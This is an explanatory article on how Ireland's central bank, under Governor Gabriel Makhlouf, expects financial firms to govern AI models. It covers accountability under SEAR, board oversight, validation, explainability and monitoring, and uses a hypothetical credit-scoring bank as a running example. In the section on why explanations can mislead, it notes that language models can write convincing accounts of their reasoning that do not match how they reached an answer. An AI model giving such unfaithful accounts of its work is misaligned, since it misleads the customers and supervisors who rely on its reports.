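# Gabriel Makhlouf on governance, model risk and accountability when financial firms use AI

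## Who Makhlouf is and what the Central Bank asks of firms using AI

Gabriel Makhlouf is the Governor of the Central Bank of Ireland (the Central Bank), which supervises the country's banks, insurers, investment funds, payment firms and credit unions. He took office on 1 September 2019. Before that he ran the New Zealand Treasury for eight years, and earlier he was private secretary to Gordon Brown when Brown was Britain's finance minister. In March 2026 the Irish government nominated him for a second seven-year term, which began that September and runs to 2033.

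Financial firms in Ireland now use artificial intelligence to spot fraud, answer customers, price insurance and help write software. If a system turns down a loan it should have granted, or stops working because a supplier's computers have failed, someone in the firm has to answer for it. Makhlouf and the Central Bank have set out what they expect firms to do before anything goes wrong. Only a small part of this is in Makhlouf's own words; most of the detail is in documents the Central Bank issues as an institution, and the strictest obligations come from Irish and EU law.

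The main document is the Central Bank of Ireland's *Regulatory & Supervisory Outlook* (2026) (the Outlook), a yearly account of the main risks in the financial sector and what supervisors will examine. This edition came out in February with a foreword signed by Makhlouf. The Central Bank counts more than 3,300 firms and about 9,100 investment funds within its mandate. Much of the business is international. At the end of 2025, banks in Ireland with a global clientele held about €456 billion in assets, compared with about €317 billion at domestic retail banks. The Central Bank supervises banks as part of a system led by the European Central Bank (ECB). It has the same four aims in every sector: the protection of consumers and investors, the soundness of firms, the integrity of the financial system, and financial stability.

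### What Irish firms use AI for

The Central Bank's Outlook lists information security, fraud detection, customer-service chatbots, coding, insurance pricing, the make-up of investment portfolios and compliance work among firms' uses of AI. Surveys show that firms expect to expand their use of generative AI significantly over the next three years. Some also use agents in their internal operations. An agent is a system that carries out a multi-step task on a user's behalf, with some freedom to choose the steps. In February 2026 the Central Bank thought it was unclear how firms' use of agents would develop, although several technology firms, payment companies and card providers had already written protocols for payments that agents make.

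In a recent example, Bank of Ireland, a commercial lender separate from the Central Bank, launched a generative AI tool in April 2026. By late October the tool had identified €55 million in potential tax refunds for customers, The Irish Times reported in *Bank of Ireland ‘accelerating’ AI's role in fraud detection and financial guidance* (2026). Almost 7,000 employees had completed courses on AI services such as Microsoft Copilot. Both figures are the bank's own, and the refund total doesn't show how much customers have received. The case shows that AI has moved beyond the back office to work in which a mistake could directly affect a customer.

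In a June 2025 Ipsos survey that the Central Bank cites in the Outlook, 46% of Irish respondents were concerned about bias and discrimination by AI, 50% were concerned about data protection, and 78% supported more openness about where products and services use AI.

### How much force each kind of statement has

A firm that ignores a speech by Makhlouf breaks no rule and loses only early notice of what supervisors may ask about later. The letter he sent in January 2026 to Simon Harris, the Tánaiste (deputy prime minister) and Minister for Finance, also puts no duty on firms. According to Makhlouf's foreword to the Outlook, he used the letter to set out the Central Bank's view of the economy and its regulatory priorities for the year. The letter arguably carries more weight than a speech, because in it the Governor tells the government what the Central Bank intends to do.

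The Outlook relates more directly to a firm's daily business. It sets out supervisory expectations, meaning what supervisors will look for when they examine a firm, and the main inspections and reviews they plan in each sector. These expectations are not law, but a bank that disregards one can expect awkward questions at its next inspection, and probably a list of things to put right.

According to the Central Bank's Outlook, supervisors who find material breaches of regulations can turn to a range of stronger tools, including enforcement, if their concerns persist after they have raised them with the firm. A firm therefore risks enforcement for breaching a regulation, not for departing from the Outlook as such. In practice, the same failing may do both. For example, a bank that cannot show who oversees its credit model has missed an expectation and may well have broken a governance rule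 too.

Four sets of rules matter most here. The EU AI Act regulates AI in every industry. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) governs how financial firms manage technology risk. Ireland's Senior Executive Accountability Regime (SEAR) requires firms to set out which senior person is responsible for what. Ireland's Consumer Protection Code covers how firms treat customers, and a revised version took effect in March 2026.

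### What Makhlouf has said about AI, 2023 to 2026

Makhlouf's own remarks on AI are short, and they are easiest to follow in order of date.

- **8 November 2023, Dublin.** Makhlouf, in *Putting principles into practice* (2023), opened the Central Bank's yearly Financial System Conference without mentioning AI. He spoke of digitalisation, which would bring consumers greater choice and access but also new risks, and he gave the starting date for SEAR, 1 July 2024.
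- **8 November 2024, Singapore.** The Central Bank of Ireland's *Speeches and publications* page lists this address as *Navigating a shifting landscape*. In the organiser's summary, GFTN's *Central Bank Strategies for 2025*, the regulatory priorities include putting DORA into effect and building stronger capabilities in AI and in tokenisation, which means issuing assets as digital tokens on a shared ledger.
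- **18 November 2024, Dublin.** Makhlouf, in *Meeting challenges of a changing financial system* (2024), named payments, tokenisation and AI as the areas likely to bring the next widespread technological developments in finance. He gave AI's risks one sentence. AI could transform existing problems such as interpretability (whether people can follow how a system reaches its result), fairness and the ethical use of data, and it could sharpen others, such as cyber risk and governance. For detail, a footnote sends readers to the 2024 edition of the Outlook.
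- **25 November 2025, Dublin.** Makhlouf's *Better Rules, Better Outcomes* (2025) was a speech about financial regulation in general. In a press release on the same conference, the Central Bank of Ireland (2025) quotes him on simplification. A review of the corporate governance requirements in 2026 was to remove duplication, but the standards that the Central Bank expects of firms "won't be lowered".
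- **26 February 2026.** In the foreword to the Outlook, Makhlouf calls firms' response to technological change a key priority. He does not mention AI by name.
- **8 October 2026, Dublin.** At a book launch, Makhlouf said that bank directors need enough expertise to judge what AI can offer and where it may fall short, as EconoTimes reported in *Irish Central Bank Governor Urges Clear Accountability as Banks Weigh AI* (2026). He announced no change of policy.

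The risks Makhlouf names changed little between November 2024 and October 2026, and both times they included cyber risk and governance. But in 2024 he mostly treated AI as something that the Central Bank itself had to get better at, and that industry and policymakers would have to manage together. By October 2026 he was talking about what an individual director must be able to do.

These remarks don't cover how a firm should test a model or how much explanation a rejected borrower should get. Makhlouf's colleagues discussed the customer's side earlier and at more length. Colm Kincaid, as the Central Bank's director of consumer protection, devoted a whole speech to it, *Financial consumer protection and market conduct considerations of AI in finance* (May 2024). The Outlook sets out what the Central Bank now asks of firms.

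### The risk rating and the four standards

In the Outlook, the Central Bank sorts risks to the financial sector into ten areas and gives each a colour. Only operational risk, which includes breakdowns and cyberattacks, is rated red. Data, modelling and AI risks are one step lower, at amber/red, along with financial crime and asset valuations. The Central Bank thinks data, modelling and AI risks have risen since the year before, and it thinks the same of only one other area, asset valuations.

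Model risk is the risk of loss or harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or wrongly used. The Central Bank links its rise to the many firms now adopting AI tools from third-party providers. Leading firms have long used advanced models, but models now drive more decisions in more firms. An unstable world adds to the risk, since a model built on past data is least reliable when conditions differ from the past. The rating is a judgement that combines all sectors and looks about two years ahead, so a given firm may be in a much better or worse position.

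A hypothetical Irish bank receives 1,200 loan applications a day. It buys an AI credit-scoring tool, which estimates how likely each applicant is to repay and runs on a large US cloud. If the tool misjudges one application in a hundred, 12 people a day get a wrong score, or about 3,000 over a year of 250 working days.

The Central Bank sets four standards for firms that deploy AI. They appear in an unsigned article in the Outlook, so they are the institution's standards rather than a personal statement by Makhlouf.

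Strategic alignment means that the use of AI has to suit the business problem. The invented bank should be able to say whether it wants faster answers, fewer bad loans or lower costs. It should also be able to explain why this tool is a sensible way to get them, without relying on the fact that a competitor has bought one.

For accountability and explainability, a firm should make clear who is responsible, keep human oversight of decisions and be able to explain them. Explainability is the extent to which people can get an accurate and usable account of why a system produced a given result. The bank might make a manager responsible for the tool, let loan staff overrule it, and give each refused applicant a reason they can understand.

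Proportionate governance matches the effort spent on risk management to the scale, scope and sensitivity of the use. A tool that scores 1,200 loan applicants a day needs far more than a chatbot that gives out branch opening hours, even if the scoring tool cost the bank less to buy.

Under the compliance standard, the firm should have processes that ensure it meets all its obligations under the AI Act, including those on transparency. This standard is demanding for this bank because credit scoring is one of the few uses of AI in finance that the Act classes as high-risk.

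In the four things it asks of firms, the Central Bank uses "must" for strategic alignment and governance, and "should" for accountability and compliance. The choice of verb doesn't show what is legally binding, because obeying the AI Act is a legal duty even though compliance is only a "should".

### Why the Central Bank relies on existing rules

The Central Bank sets out the four standards in a few lines and has not written a separate rulebook for them. In the Outlook, it says that many of AI's risks are not new, that existing regulations and standards already cover them, and that the AI Act is a "targeted addition".

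Under the Consumer Protection Code, the invented bank has to look after the interests of the 12 people a day who get a wrong score, whether the error came from an AI tool or a careless loan officer. If SEAR applies to the bank, a senior person has to be responsible for lending, and buying software does not move that responsibility to the seller. If the cloud fails, DORA applies just as it would if the bank ran an ordinary database there. The AI Act adds further duties because the tool scores people for credit.

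According to the Central Bank, the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets are converging on the same approach, which treats AI as part of a firm's ordinary risk management rather than separately. A firm therefore cannot wait for AI-specific rules before it puts its governance in order, or leave AI to a technology team that works apart from the rest of its risk control.

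The argument is sound, but it covers only "many" of the risks, and the Central Bank doesn't list the ones that existing rules miss. Agents are the most likely source of such risks because, as the Central Bank acknowledges, a system made of several models and tools can be hard to understand even for its developers.

The Central Bank concedes in the Outlook that methods for assessing how AI may harm customers, and for judging whether safeguards work, lag far behind the industry's technology. Public authorities and academic researchers have a very small fraction of the computing power and money that the leading AI companies can spend on safety testing. The Central Bank plans to do more evaluation work itself. For now, the invented bank and its supervisor could agree that the credit tool has to treat applicants fairly and still have no settled way to check whether it does.

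## Deciding to use AI and naming who answers for it

Before buying an AI tool, a bank has to decide whether it needs one. Under the Central Bank's standard of strategic alignment, whoever writes the purchase proposal for the board has to do most of that assessment.

A useful paper for the invented bank with 1,200 loan applications a day would start with how well the bank judges applicants now. Suppose its present scorecard, a table of points for income, debts and so on, misjudges 13 applicants a day, and the AI tool would misjudge 12. The board has to weigh that gain of one better decision a day, or 250 a year, against the licence fee, the reliance on a US cloud and the legal duties that come with a high-risk AI system. If the scorecard misjudges 40 a day, the same tool would prevent about 7,000 wrong scores a year, and the purchase would be much easier to defend. Directors can't tell these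 two situations apart if the paper gives only the tool's accuracy.

The paper should also distinguish the error of refusing someone who would have repaid, which harms the customer, from that of lending to someone who cannot repay, which harms both the customer and the bank. It should estimate the cost of at least one alternative, such as a better scorecard or more loan officers, and state what result would make the bank stop using the tool. Directors will find it easier to agree on that result before the bank has spent the money and moved the loan officers to other work.

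### What Makhlouf asked of boards in October 2026

Makhlouf discussed the board's role at the launch of Clarke and Livada's *The Evolution of Bank Governance in the EU* (2026). The book is about the Capital Requirements Directive, a central piece of EU banking law, and it also covers AI risk management. According to EconoTimes, Makhlouf said that directors should have enough expertise to judge AI's limits and that boards should be prepared to challenge management's direction. EconoTimes paraphrases him throughout, so the exact wording may not be his.

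The two requests depend on each other. A director who knows that a credit model learned from loans made in good years can ask how it will perform in a recession. Without that knowledge, even a director who is willing to challenge management has to accept its assurance that the model works.

Makhlouf also said that clearly defined roles can help people accept responsibility for decisions and flag concerns. This seems plausible, because if three managers share a tool, each can assume that another has reported a rise in complaints. But clear roles could also discourage reporting, since a manager who expects to take all the blame has a reason to keep quiet. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how the firm, and later the Central Bank, treats people who report a problem early.

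### How SEAR assigns responsibility

SEAR is based on the Central Bank (Individual Accountability Framework) Act 2023. It covers banks, most insurers, and investment firms that trade on their own account, underwrite securities or hold clients' assets, as well as Irish branches of such firms from outside the European Economic Area. It does not cover credit unions or fund management companies. It began applying to executives in July 2024 and to non-executive directors a year later.

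The regime is based on certain senior posts, known as pre-approval controlled functions (PCFs), which a firm can fill only with the Central Bank's prior approval. Directors, chief executives and chief risk officers all hold PCFs. Some responsibilities come with the post. The regulations list others, and the firm must assign each applicable one to a named person. The firm then adds any important area of its business that the list misses.

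Each PCF holder has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that person answers for. The firm also keeps a management responsibilities map, which shows how the statements fit together and who reports to whom. At the invented bank, a quick check would be to look for the credit tool in both documents. Responsibility for "lending" probably includes it, but a bank that wants to avoid an argument later will name the tool in one person's statement, which it can do whether or not any responsibility in the regulations mentions AI.

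Each PCF holder then has a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent the firm from breaching its obligations in that person's area. If the tool causes the bank to breach the rules, whether the PCF holder met this duty depends on what someone in that job could reasonably have done in the circumstances, including the complexity of the business and what the person knew or should have known. A head of lending who saw refusals rise, asked why and restricted the tool is in a strong position, even if customers suffered some harm first. Never looking at the figures would be hard to defend, even if the fault lay deep in the supplier's software.

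The 2023 Act also sets conduct standards for individuals, including those at many firms outside SEAR. Among other things, senior people must take reasonable steps to ensure that they delegate tasks to suitable people and oversee the work. A manager at a fund company, which SEAR does not cover, could therefore breach the standards by handing an AI project to a junior analyst and never asking about it again.

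### Which executive should own the credit tool

Makhlouf called for defined roles but did not say which executive should take charge of AI. The right choice will differ between firms, and the invented bank has three plausible candidates.

The head of lending is the strongest candidate to answer for the tool. The tool does part of the lending department's work, and its mistakes show up there as complaints from refused customers and as loans that go bad. The head of lending can also change how staff use the scores or send them back to the old scorecard. The main worry is that a manager with a target for loan volumes may be slow to question a tool that approves loans quickly. The bank also has to check that its head of lending holds a PCF. If not, the PCF holder to whom the head of lending reports should have the responsibility under SEAR.

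Although the chief risk officer probably understands models better and has no sales target, their job is to check the risks that other departments take. If they owned the tool, they would be checking their own work, and like any owner they would want it to look like a good purchase.

The chief operating officer deals with suppliers and keeps the bank's systems running, which might be enough for a tool that summarises internal documents. But a credit tool can run all year without interruption and still refuse credit to the wrong people, and a chief operating officer has no particular reason to notice.

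The bank would do best to make the head of lending the owner and give the other two separate, narrower responsibilities. Each would keep different evidence.

| Executive | What they answer for | Evidence of reasonable steps |
|---|---|---|
| Head of lending | Using the tool, and stopping it | The reasons for choosing it; monthly figures on refusals, complaints and overruled scores; dated notes of what changed as a result |
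| Chief risk officer | Independent checks and limits on use | Test reports; objections raised and the replies; any refusal to approve a wider use |
| Chief operating officer | The supplier and the fallback | Checks made before signing; notices of software changes, with proof that lending and risk staff received them; results of exercises without the tool |

Suppose the supplier updates the model in March, and by May refusals of self-employed applicants have doubled. The chief operating officer should have the March notice and a record of sending it on. The chief risk officer should be able to show that risk staff tested the new version, or why they thought a test unnecessary. The head of lending should have the April figures and a note of what they did about them. If the notice never left the chief operating officer's department, the records will show that the failure began there, but a head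 of lending who had the April figures and did nothing is still accountable for that.

A firm can keep complete records and still have poor oversight. McMunn (2026), a deputy governor of the Central Bank, said in *Reinforcing the foundations*, a July speech to the funds industry, that documentation alone does not make governance resilient and that firms have to practise and test it. In the example, a dozen monthly reports that nobody questioned would be weaker evidence of oversight than one email in which someone asked why refusals had doubled.

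### Directors and systems they do not fully understand

Board members are further from the tool than any of these executives. International Banker's *Approving AI Is the Easy Part. Can Financial-Services Boards Challenge It?* (2026) notes that they are often responsible for outcomes even when AI operates independently and they may not understand it. It seems unfair to blame people for the behaviour of a system they cannot follow. Capable people may also decline to join bank boards if they think the law requires the impossible.

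Directors already answer for work that most of them could not do themselves, such as valuing a complicated derivative or rebuilding the bank's payment system. They need to know what a system is for, how it tends to fail and how they would find out if it did. For the credit tool, a director could ask how many creditworthy applicants it refuses, whether they come mostly from particular groups, and whether loan officers are usually right when they overrule it. A director can ask these questions without knowing the mathematics, but needs some expertise to recognise a poor answer. One or two directors with that expertise may be enough on a board of ten, as long as the others do not leave every technology question to them.

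The reasonable-steps test answers much of the complaint about fairness, since it judges directors on what they did and does not require them to foresee every error. It helps less when nobody can answer a director's questions. McMunn said that firms must be able to explain how their models work, who is accountable for the outputs and how they govern the models. If neither the bank's staff nor the supplier can tell the board when the credit tool is likely to go wrong, more training for directors will not help, and the board should refuse the tool or confine it to uses where a mistake would do little harm. As McMunn put it, "it is humans who choose to deploy them". She also cited an ECB colleague's view that AI does not dilute responsibility and, if anything, raises the standard.

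It is harder to say how well boards manage this in practice. The nearest Irish evidence in McMunn's speech is a review of how fund management companies oversee work they delegate to others, such as choosing investments. Supervisors surveyed all 121 companies, did closer desk-based reviews of 41 and inspected 21 on site. McMunn said most delivered strong oversight. Supervisors found that some had problems with board independence, staffing and contingency plans, relied too much on committees elsewhere in the group, and had limited access to data.

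Two of the weaknesses would matter a great deal for a board judging an AI tool, though the review was not about AI and fund companies are not banks. Many financial firms in Ireland belong to foreign groups, and a parent company in New York might choose one credit tool for all its subsidiaries. An Irish board that defers to the group's technology committee and cannot get figures on Irish customers has no good way to tell whether the tool suits those customers, even if its directors know a lot about AI. McMunn's principle that boards cannot delegate away responsibility and accountability seems to apply here too.

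### Overlapping rules and the promised reviews

Several sets of rules now cover similar ground. PwC Luxembourg's *CRD VI in Luxembourg* describes how the latest version of the Capital Requirements Directive requires banks to allocate responsibilities explicitly. SEAR already makes Irish banks do much the same. DORA gives boards their own duties over technology, and the AI Act adds more for credit scoring. The invented bank could end up describing the head of lending's part in the tool in four separate documents. If a different team writes each one, the descriptions may not agree, and the bank will lose the clarity the rules should provide. It would be sensible for the bank to settle the division of work once and use the same wording in every document.

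Makhlouf accepts part of this complaint. At the October 2026 book launch he called for clearer regulation and fewer overlapping requirements. He had described the programme in more detail in November 2025, saying that Irish requirements must evolve in step with EU law. The Central Bank would check more than 50 Irish insurance instruments for overlaps and gaps, and would simplify temporary appointments to PCFs. A review of SEAR in 2027 would follow the 2026 corporate governance review.

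In the same speech, Makhlouf set limits on simplification. He said a financial system as large as Ireland's could not run on one-page rules, and he defended detail that adds resilience, clarity or fairness. The Central Bank would maintain its standards and write new rules if the risks changed. "We will not dial back our supervision," he said. Banks have some reason to hope for fewer forms, but Makhlouf did not suggest that the people named on those forms would have less responsibility.

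The clearest change since then has been in funds. In July 2026 McMunn announced a review, to take place that year, of the governance arrangements for fund management companies, with a consultation planned for early 2027. The review is meant to simplify the guidance and PCF rules for these companies and to consider how SEAR might apply proportionately to the funds sector. It could therefore bring more people under SEAR. The Irish Times' *Central Bank seeks public’s views* (2026) reported in June that the Central Bank had also asked the public how it should update its regulation.

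For banks, Makhlouf gave a year for the governance review but no date for new requirements. A bank that bought a credit tool today would have to name the tool's owner under the current rules, and would gain little by waiting for the SEAR review.

### What the High Court judgment means for individuals

Naming a responsible person has less effect if the Central Bank cannot act fairly against that person when something goes wrong. In April 2026 the High Court found that the Central Bank had failed to act fairly in a case about a fund manager that did not involve AI. The case arose under the fitness and probity regime, the rules under which the Central Bank vets people for important posts and can ban those it considers unfit. If a person does not accept a ban, the Central Bank has to ask the High Court to confirm it.

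In February 2022, the Central Bank issued a one-year ban against the former chief executive of an Irish fund management company. According to RTÉ, the executive was accused of not telling the Central Bank about an internal investigation into a UK fund manager, which followed a whistleblower's claims. The executive was acting on legal advice that disclosure was unnecessary. The Irish Times reported in *High Court strikes down Central Bank sanction over 'serious errors'* (2026) that the Central Bank had concluded the executive was untruthful and misleading.

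The court refused to confirm the one-year ban. David Barniville, president of the High Court, found "many breaches" of the executive's right to fair procedures. In a 184-page judgment, he described the investigation as "irretrievably tainted" by errors, The Irish Times (2026) reported. The court did uphold the decision to open and conduct an investigation, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Central Bank statement on High Court judgment* (2026). According to the same statement, the court heard the case in December 2022, told the parties the result in May 2025 and published its judgment on 17 April 2026.

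In July, Makhlouf said that the Central Bank was taking the judgment "very seriously" and would "fully" implement its findings, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank to review enforcement regime after scathing High Court judgment* (2026). Later that month, the Central Bank confirmed in its *Feedback Statement Prohibition Notices under the Fitness and Probity Regime (CP166)* (2026) that it was reviewing what the case means for its procedures, particularly oral hearings. The Central Bank also notes that the 2023 Act added safeguards to the investigation process. These safeguards came after the ban, so a new investigation would follow different rules. It is uncertain whether the safeguards would have satisfied the judge.

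The judgment does not weaken the duty to take reasonable steps. Whether someone met that duty is a different legal question from whether they are fit to hold a post. In its feedback statement, the Central Bank of Ireland says fitness cases are about the suitability of individuals and do not investigate the failings of institutions. A head of lending whose tool misjudges 3,000 people a year may have made an honest mistake, which would not by itself show dishonesty or incompetence. If the same person hid the figures from supervisors, their fitness would be in doubt whatever technology the tool used.

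The Central Bank also finds it difficult to imagine a case in which a board's collective suitability would be relevant to banning an individual. If the board as a whole knows too little about AI, the firm has to fix that through training and appointments, but the gap would be a poor reason to ban any one director.

The need for fair procedures still applies when a case concerns an AI tool. To show that an executive failed to take reasonable steps over the tool, the Central Bank would have to establish what the supplier and the technical staff told that person, and when. Much of the evidence would be technical, witnesses might well disagree, and the executive would need a proper chance to respond. Dated records help executives who acted sensibly, and they help a supervisor prove its case against those who did not.

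Bans are uncommon. By July 2026 the Central Bank's website carried 12 statements on prohibitions, ten current and two expired, whereas RTÉ reports that more than 30,000 people have received approval to work in the sector since 2014. The Central Bank publishes such statements only where it thinks this appropriate, so the true number of bans may be higher. It has never used its power to let a person stay in post under conditions, which might suit an executive who runs lending well but has shown poor judgement about AI. The Central Bank declined to speculate on how such conditions would work, because so much would depend on the facts of the case.

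## Testing the model, its data and its explanations

Once the hypothetical bank has made its head of lending the owner of the credit tool, the chief risk officer's staff have to find out whether the tool works. The Central Bank's published expectations set out aims, such as reliable data and decisions people can explain, but leave the methods to firms. They include no pass mark for a credit model, so the bank has to choose its own tests and alarm levels and be ready to defend them to an inspector.

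### Checking the data

A credit model learns from records of past customers, so errors in those records end up in its scores. The Central Bank has looked at data quality in thematic reviews and inspections. It sets out the lessons in the Outlook but does not say how many firms had problems.

The Central Bank often finds that a problem has several causes. Poor data governance or a lack of resources may start the problem, and a poor culture can prolong it, because staff who don't feel safe will not report a data set they believe is wrong or a model whose output has serious limitations. It therefore thinks firms that fix only their IT are unlikely to solve the problem for good.

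Suppose the invented bank's application form asks for a monthly salary. Self-employed people leave the box blank, and the system stores the blank as zero. If one applicant in 20 is self-employed, the credit tool will treat 60 people a day as having no income. A loan officer who corrects the figure by hand helps only that customer. If the bank investigated, blamed human error and sent its loan officers on a course, the form would still produce zeros. Later retraining the tool on those records would build the mistake into the model.

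The Central Bank accepts that a full repair can take several years, but it criticises firms that only ever deal with the immediate problem, an approach it calls neither efficient nor sustainable. It wants clear responsibility for data, well-tested controls and leaders who can accept bad news. It has also found weaknesses in how some banks collect and report risk data, and it planned to follow up on the repairs throughout 2026.

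However well the bank cleans its records, it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The tool's wrongful refusals are therefore much harder to count than its bad loans, which show up when borrowers default. If the bank is willing to accept some extra losses, it could approve a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and see how many repay.

### What the ECB asks of machine learning

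The ECB's guide to internal models goes into far more detail than the Outlook. It covers the models that banks use, with the ECB's permission, to calculate how much capital they need. In July 2025, the ECB revised the guide and clarified what it expects of machine learning (ECB, 2025). The current edition, from June 2026, keeps that part (ECB, 2026). The guide defines machine learning as complex statistical techniques that typically have many parameters and give results that are hard to explain. This definition excludes logistic regression, a traditional method for building scorecards.

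The guide does not cover a tool that only helps decide who gets a loan, unless the bank also uses the tool to calculate its capital. The guide is also not law. According to PwC Legal's *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations* (2026), the ECB has expressly stated that its supervisory expectations are non-binding. It would still be sensible for the invented bank to borrow from the guide, because the guide describes actual tests.

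The ECB expects banks to examine the inputs to a machine learning model more closely than usual, including their formats, the treatment of missing values and possible sources of bias. That check should catch the zero incomes. Where staff label past cases by judgement, such as by marking a borrower as unlikely to pay, the bank should also check that different people apply the label in the same way.

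### Validation before use

Validation is an independent check of whether a model is fit for its purpose. A credit model assumes that new borrowers will behave like earlier ones with similar incomes and debts, which is why the Central Bank worries about a future unlike the past. It notes in the Outlook that Irish borrowers have largely withstood the shocks and interest rate rises of recent years. Recent loan records may therefore include few people who got into serious difficulty, which would give a model trained on them little evidence of what happens in a deep recession.

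The basic precaution is to test the model on loans it has not seen, and the ECB wants validators to pay particular attention to two kinds of test. A bank with loans from 2019 to 2023 can train the model on four-fifths of them and check how well it predicts the rest, which is an out-of-sample test. It can then try the model on loans from 2024, which is an out-of-time test. A model that does well in training but badly on the held-back loans has probably memorised its examples, a fault known as overfitting. One that fails only on the 2024 loans has probably learned patterns that no longer hold.

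The bank can't learn much from either test about how the model would perform in a recession if the data doesn't include one. It can at least change the inputs by hand, for instance by cutting every applicant's income by 10%, and check whether the scores respond sensibly. This is a weak substitute for data from a real recession, when people whose incomes haven't changed may also start to default.

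The ECB also asks validators to check how far the results depend on the developer's choices and on chance. Training often involves random steps. If the bank trained the tool twice on the same data and the second version gave 30 of the day's 1,200 applicants a different answer, chance would have decided those 30 cases. The ECB expects developers to store the starting values for the random numbers so someone else can rebuild the same model.

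Validators should also ask whether the model needs to be so complex. In the earlier example, the old scorecard misjudged 13 applicants a day and the AI tool 12. If the bank tested each on a separate set of applications, each set would need about 119,000 applications, almost 100 working days' worth, for a gap that small to reach twice its standard error (a measure of how much the result varies by chance). A supplier's trial on 5,000 applications would be very weak evidence of such an advantage.

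The people who validate a capital model should be separate from those who built it. A small bank may be able to keep both groups in one unit, but the ECB thinks extensive use of machine learning may call for stronger separation, such as two units under different senior managers. It expects banks to validate a model before first use and at least once a year after that, and to run some checks more often on complex models.

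A bank that buys an AI model may not be able to examine how it works. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), cites a UK survey in which half the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. Regulators disagree about what a bank should do in that case. US guidance lets banks rely more on comparing a bought model with others and on changing its inputs to see how its outputs change. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates says a model is not fit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it. The Emirati rule is safer for customers, but a bank that applied it strictly could use very few of the language models now on sale.

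### What a customer, a director and a supervisor need

When a bank turns a customer down, the customer wants to know why, whether the facts were right and what might change the decision. A list of 200 model inputs would not help. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that the best explanation for ordinary customers may be the smallest change that would reverse the decision, such as "your mortgage would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower". Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the part a high-risk system played in certain decisions that significantly affect them.

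A director who questions management about the tool needs to see the general pattern in its results, including which inputs matter most across all applicants. Explanations of single cases can help the director understand the figures, but the director would learn little from ten well-explained refusals about the other 300,000 applications in a year.

Supervisors need enough information to check the bank's explanations themselves. For capital models, the ECB expects documentation that lets a qualified outsider understand the method and reproduce the model. It also expects the bank to record the weaknesses of its explanation tools. The bank should work out what each audience needs and make every explanation accurate, robust and specific enough for the recipient to act on.

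### Why explanations can mislead

Some models are simple enough for people to follow directly. A decision tree, for example, is a series of yes-or-no questions. For more complex models, banks use a separate technique to explain a result after the model has produced it.

SHAP, one of the most widely used explanation methods, divides a prediction among the inputs. It adds the inputs in every possible order, measures how much each one changes the prediction and averages the results. Suppose the average applicant has a 4% risk of default. High debt alone would raise the risk to 7%, and a new job alone to 5%, but together they raise it to 12%. If SHAP adds debt first, debt accounts for 3 points and the job for 5. If it adds the job first, the job accounts for 1 point and debt for 7. Averaging the two orders gives debt 5 points and the job 3.

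The arithmetic is correct, but a customer could easily misread it. Someone told that debt adds 5 points might expect that paying it off would bring them down to 7%, but the model would put them at 5%. The averages also don't show that half of the 8-point increase comes from the combination of high debt and a new job.

Explanations that name the smallest change have a different weakness, because they let the bank choose which reason to give. If the bank refuses only people who have both high debt and a new job, it could truthfully tell this applicant either to reduce the debt or to wait until the job is no longer new. It could always choose the reason the applicant is least likely to dispute.

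Pérez-Cruz and colleagues collect research on other failures. Rudin (2019) explains how such techniques can misrepresent what the underlying model does. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) show that small changes in the input can produce very different explanations. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) show that people can manipulate explanations so that they mislead users but still sound plausible. There is also no agreed measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. These studies show that the techniques can fail, but not how often they do so in banks.

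Language models add another problem because they can write a convincing account of their reasoning that does not match how they reached the answer. The invented bank should not send customers a reason written by a chatbot unless someone has checked it against the credit model.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues still think regulators may have to trade some explainability for performance. They would consider allowing a model that falls somewhat short on explainability if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. In return, the firm would accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests, more human oversight and an automatic stop in extreme conditions. For capital calculations, regulators could limit such models to certain kinds of lending.

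The proposal makes most sense for uses such as fraud detection, where a better model protects customers and staff can review the alerts. It is harder to accept for loan refusals, since a model's good average record does not explain why a particular person was refused. The paper also cites a Canadian report which found that complex models do not always predict better. A tool that saves one wrong decision a day would not come close to meeting the proposal's condition, and the invented bank would do better with a simpler model that its staff can explain.

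### Monitoring after launch

A model that passes every test can become inaccurate within a year. Many lenders watch for this with the population stability index, which measures how much the mix of applicants has changed since they built the model. For each score band, they subtract the old share of applicants from the new share, then multiply the difference by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old. The index is the sum of these results.

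| Score band | Share when the bank built the model | Share now | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

Lenders start to worry when the index reaches about 0.1, which is a rule of thumb, not a legal limit. An index of 0.063 would not worry them, even though the share of low-scoring applicants has grown by half. In this example, about 13 in every 100 applicants would have to move from the high band to the low band before the index passed 0.1.

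Now suppose the bank has made 1,000 loans for which the tool predicted a default rate of 4%. It expected 40 defaults and got 60. If defaults are independent, the standard deviation is the square root of 1,000 × 0.04 × 0.96, or about 6.2. The 20 extra defaults are therefore more than three standard deviations above the expected number, which would happen by chance less than one time in 500. The index did not reveal this because it only measures who applies, so stable inputs do not prove that a model is sound.

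Defaults are rarely independent, however, because a factory closure or a rise in interest rates affects many borrowers at once. A correlation of only 0.005 between each pair of loans would raise the standard deviation to about 15, and 60 defaults would then be consistent with an ordinary bad year. The bank should investigate in either case. If defaults have risen by about the same proportion in every score band, the economy is a likely cause and the model's ranking of applicants may still be useful. If they have risen mainly among borrowers with high scores, the model is a more likely cause.

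Defaults also take time to appear. Checking a 12-month prediction takes 12 months, and by then the hypothetical bank will have scored another 300,000 applications. Missed payments in the first three months, complaints, and loan officers' decisions to overrule the score can give an earlier but less certain warning.

Models that update themselves as new data arrive are harder to monitor. The ECB expects a bank that uses such a model for capital purposes to justify the choice and to prevent the model from making major changes automatically. The bank should also check whether a series of small changes has added up to a major one. Twelve monthly updates that each change 1% of decisions might all look harmless, but the people refused at the end of the year could be quite different from those refused at the start.

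### What the AI Act adds

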